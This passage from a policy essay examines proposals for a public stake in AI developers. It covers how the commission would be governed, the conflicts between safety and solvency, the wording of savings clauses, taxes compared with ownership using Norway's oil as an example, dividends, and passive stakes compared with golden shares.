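The Treasury would house the commission. Each year the treasury secretary, in coordination with the commerce secretary, would also adjust the amount of computing power that brings a model developer under the bill. The treasury secretary would also estimate the value of shares that have no market price. The U.S. Senate text of the bill would bar commissioners, their spouses and their dependents from owning shares in the companies. That removes personal temptation, but the fund would still have an interest in the companies.

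The president could dismiss commissioners only for serious faults, but a court might not uphold this protection. The Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020 and for the head of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator in 2021. Both agencies had a single director, so the protection would be easier to defend for a commission of seven.

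The bill's goals of public safety and financial solvency could conflict when a model is found to be unsafe. Suppose a developer has $6 billion in cash and spends $1 billion a month. Its new model fails a safety test, and fixing the problem would take eight months, but investors won't provide more money until the model is on sale. If the company delayed the release to fix the problem, it would be insolvent after six months. The ban on rescues is a sensible safeguard, but it would prevent the commission from using the fund's money to cover the last two months.

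The commission's directors would have to choose between the two goals in a confidential board meeting, with no law ranking one above the other. A separate regulator with safety as its only task would order the delay and publish its reasons. The commission would then have to deal with the company's finances, perhaps by finding a buyer or cutting costs, but it could not compromise on safety to improve them.

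Critics on the right object to the same mixture on different grounds. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, describes the commission as part of "an entirely new regulatory regime" for the industry. Sanders could answer that the public needs some regulator and that Congress has not created another. But if the commission is to act as a regulator, the bill should give it a regulator's duties, including publishing reasons for its decisions and allowing appeals.

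### What a savings clause would need to say

A savings clause can prevent a company from arguing in court that a public stake has replaced other laws, but ordinary wording may not be enough. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 stated that it did not impair the antitrust laws. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court agreed that the clause preserved existing claims but still rejected an antitrust claim against a telephone company, partly because a regulator already supervised the company and antitrust enforcement would add little. A judge could apply the same reasoning to an AI company with a public commission on its board.

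Car safety law also shows that a clause preserving liability may not protect every lawsuit. A federal statute said that meeting its safety standards did not exempt anyone from liability, but in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without an airbag. The Court found that the claim conflicted with the purpose of a federal rule that let carmakers introduce airbags gradually.

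In plain words, a clause for an AI stake would need to say:

1. Every federal and state law applies to the company as if the government owned none of it.
2. Regulators and courts may not treat the government's shares, votes or directors as a reason for lighter enforcement or as proof that the company obeyed the law.
3. The company needs the same permits, faces the same inspections and pays the same penalties as its competitors.
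4. People whom the company harms can sue it as before, and a government director's approval is no defence.
5. No official may relax a rule, a grant condition or a safety commitment in return for shares, and the government must publish every agreement connected with the stake.
6. The stake does not override any state law, and Congress and the states may pass stricter ones.

The second point addresses the reasoning in *Trinko*, and the third addresses the federal agencies that refused to apply for Kentucky's pollution permits. The fifth mentions grant conditions because Intel got rid of several when it gave the government shares. That deal broke no general rule, so a clause that protected only "laws" would not have covered it.

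A clause meant to preserve regulation would mostly help regulators, states and injured people who were already in court. It couldn't stop a senator from arguing that a public stake makes a new bill unnecessary, and a later Congress could repeal it.

### Sharing the wealth through taxes

The government could take a share of AI profits through taxes instead of owning stock. A tax gives officials no board seat and no reason to favour one developer over another, since they collect the same amount whichever one makes the profit. But the federal government's expected tax revenue from OpenAI may already be worth several times as much as a 5% stake, so relying on taxes would still leave it with a financial incentive to regulate the industry lightly.

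Norway shows how large that temptation can be. It taxes oil profits at 78%, and companies can deduct what they spend on safety. If Equinor spends 1 billion kroner on safer equipment, it pays 780 million less in tax, and its shareholders bear the other 220 million. The state owns 67% of Equinor, so it bears about 147 million of that. In total, the state bears about 93% of the cost.

| Who pays for 1 billion kroner of safety equipment | Amount |
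|---|---|
| The state, through lower tax | 780 million |
| The state, through its shares | 147 million |
| Private shareholders | 73 million |

Even so, the historian Helge Ryggvik calls Norway's approach to offshore safety strict. The deduction may even help, since oil companies have less reason to resist safety spending when the state pays for most of it. Revenue more obviously influences whether Norway drills at all. Its governments have kept offering new areas for exploration despite their climate targets. An AI safety agency might likewise find it easier to demand better testing than to keep a profitable type of model off the market.

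The kind of tax also matters. Suppose a model brings in $10 billion of sales and then causes an accident that costs its developer $10 billion in compensation. A 3% tax on sales would still raise $300 million, while a tax on profits would raise nothing from that model. A profits tax therefore gives the treasury a reason to care about accidents the developer has to pay for, whereas a sales tax, like the government's cut of Nvidia's chip sales to China, gives it a reason to want the product sold.

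Another proposal is to tax the fortunes that founders and investors make when AI companies sell shares to the public. Campaigners called for this in November, according to Common Dreams' *Public Warning* (2026), and one warned that AI money would have "billions more to shape the rules meant to hold it accountable". Such a tax would leave less money for political campaigns against regulation, whereas a 5% public stake would take little from any founder and so barely reduce that money.

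### Gifts, dividends and funds that sell their shares

Companies can also give wealth away without involving the government. Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). In October it committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). At about the same time, Elon Musk promised to give every child in America one share of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Officials have no shares to protect if they have no control over such gifts. But a gift can still earn a company political goodwill, and it lacks the published terms that a law could require.

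Anthropic also reportedly favours a dividend, meaning cash payments to the public. A dividend's effect on regulation would depend on where the money comes from. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend for decades from a fund built with oil revenue. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023, so residents are used to large changes. The fund invests around the world, so a strict order against one oil company in Alaska has almost no effect on the fund's value. Norway's oil fund invests only abroad.

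A public AI fund could do the same by gradually selling the shares it received. If the fund kept a 5% stake in OpenAI, a 10% fall in the company's value would cost it about $4.3 billion. If it had exchanged the stake for a broad mix of shares in which OpenAI made up 2%, the same fall would cost it about $85 million. The public would give up some of the gains if OpenAI kept growing faster than other companies. The government would still want a high price until the last sale, as European governments did before they privatised their telephone companies. A fixed timetable would stop officials from putting off sales to wait for a better price, but they could still delay a safety order until after the last sale.

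### What a passive stake gives up

A passive stake makes it harder for a president to use an AI company for political ends, such as influencing the answers its models give voters. Kalash gives this as a main reason for suspending the government's votes. But the economic case for public ownership depends on an owner who can reject a manager's dangerous shortcut, which a shareholder without votes can't do. The OECD warns that ministers who interfere too much can damage a company, and that an owner who is too passive or distant makes it easier for managers to serve themselves.

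Even a majority owner may decide not to use its votes. Norway's state owned most of Statoil when the company invested in Canada's oil sands, which produce more greenhouse gas per barrel than most oil. Before he became oil minister in 2011, Ola Borten Moe said that the government could halt the investment "whenever we want", according to PE Media Network. The government continued to treat the investment as a business decision, and Statoil did not sell its oil sands holdings until 2016.

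Congress could try to combine the two designs by giving a passive fund a golden share that worked only in an emergency. The OECD accepts golden shares where they are strictly necessary to protect essential public interests such as public security. To keep politics out, an independent safety regulator could decide which models were too dangerous to release, and the fund would have to veto them. But a regulator with that much authority could order the company not to release the model, and it could give the same order to developers in which the government owned no shares.
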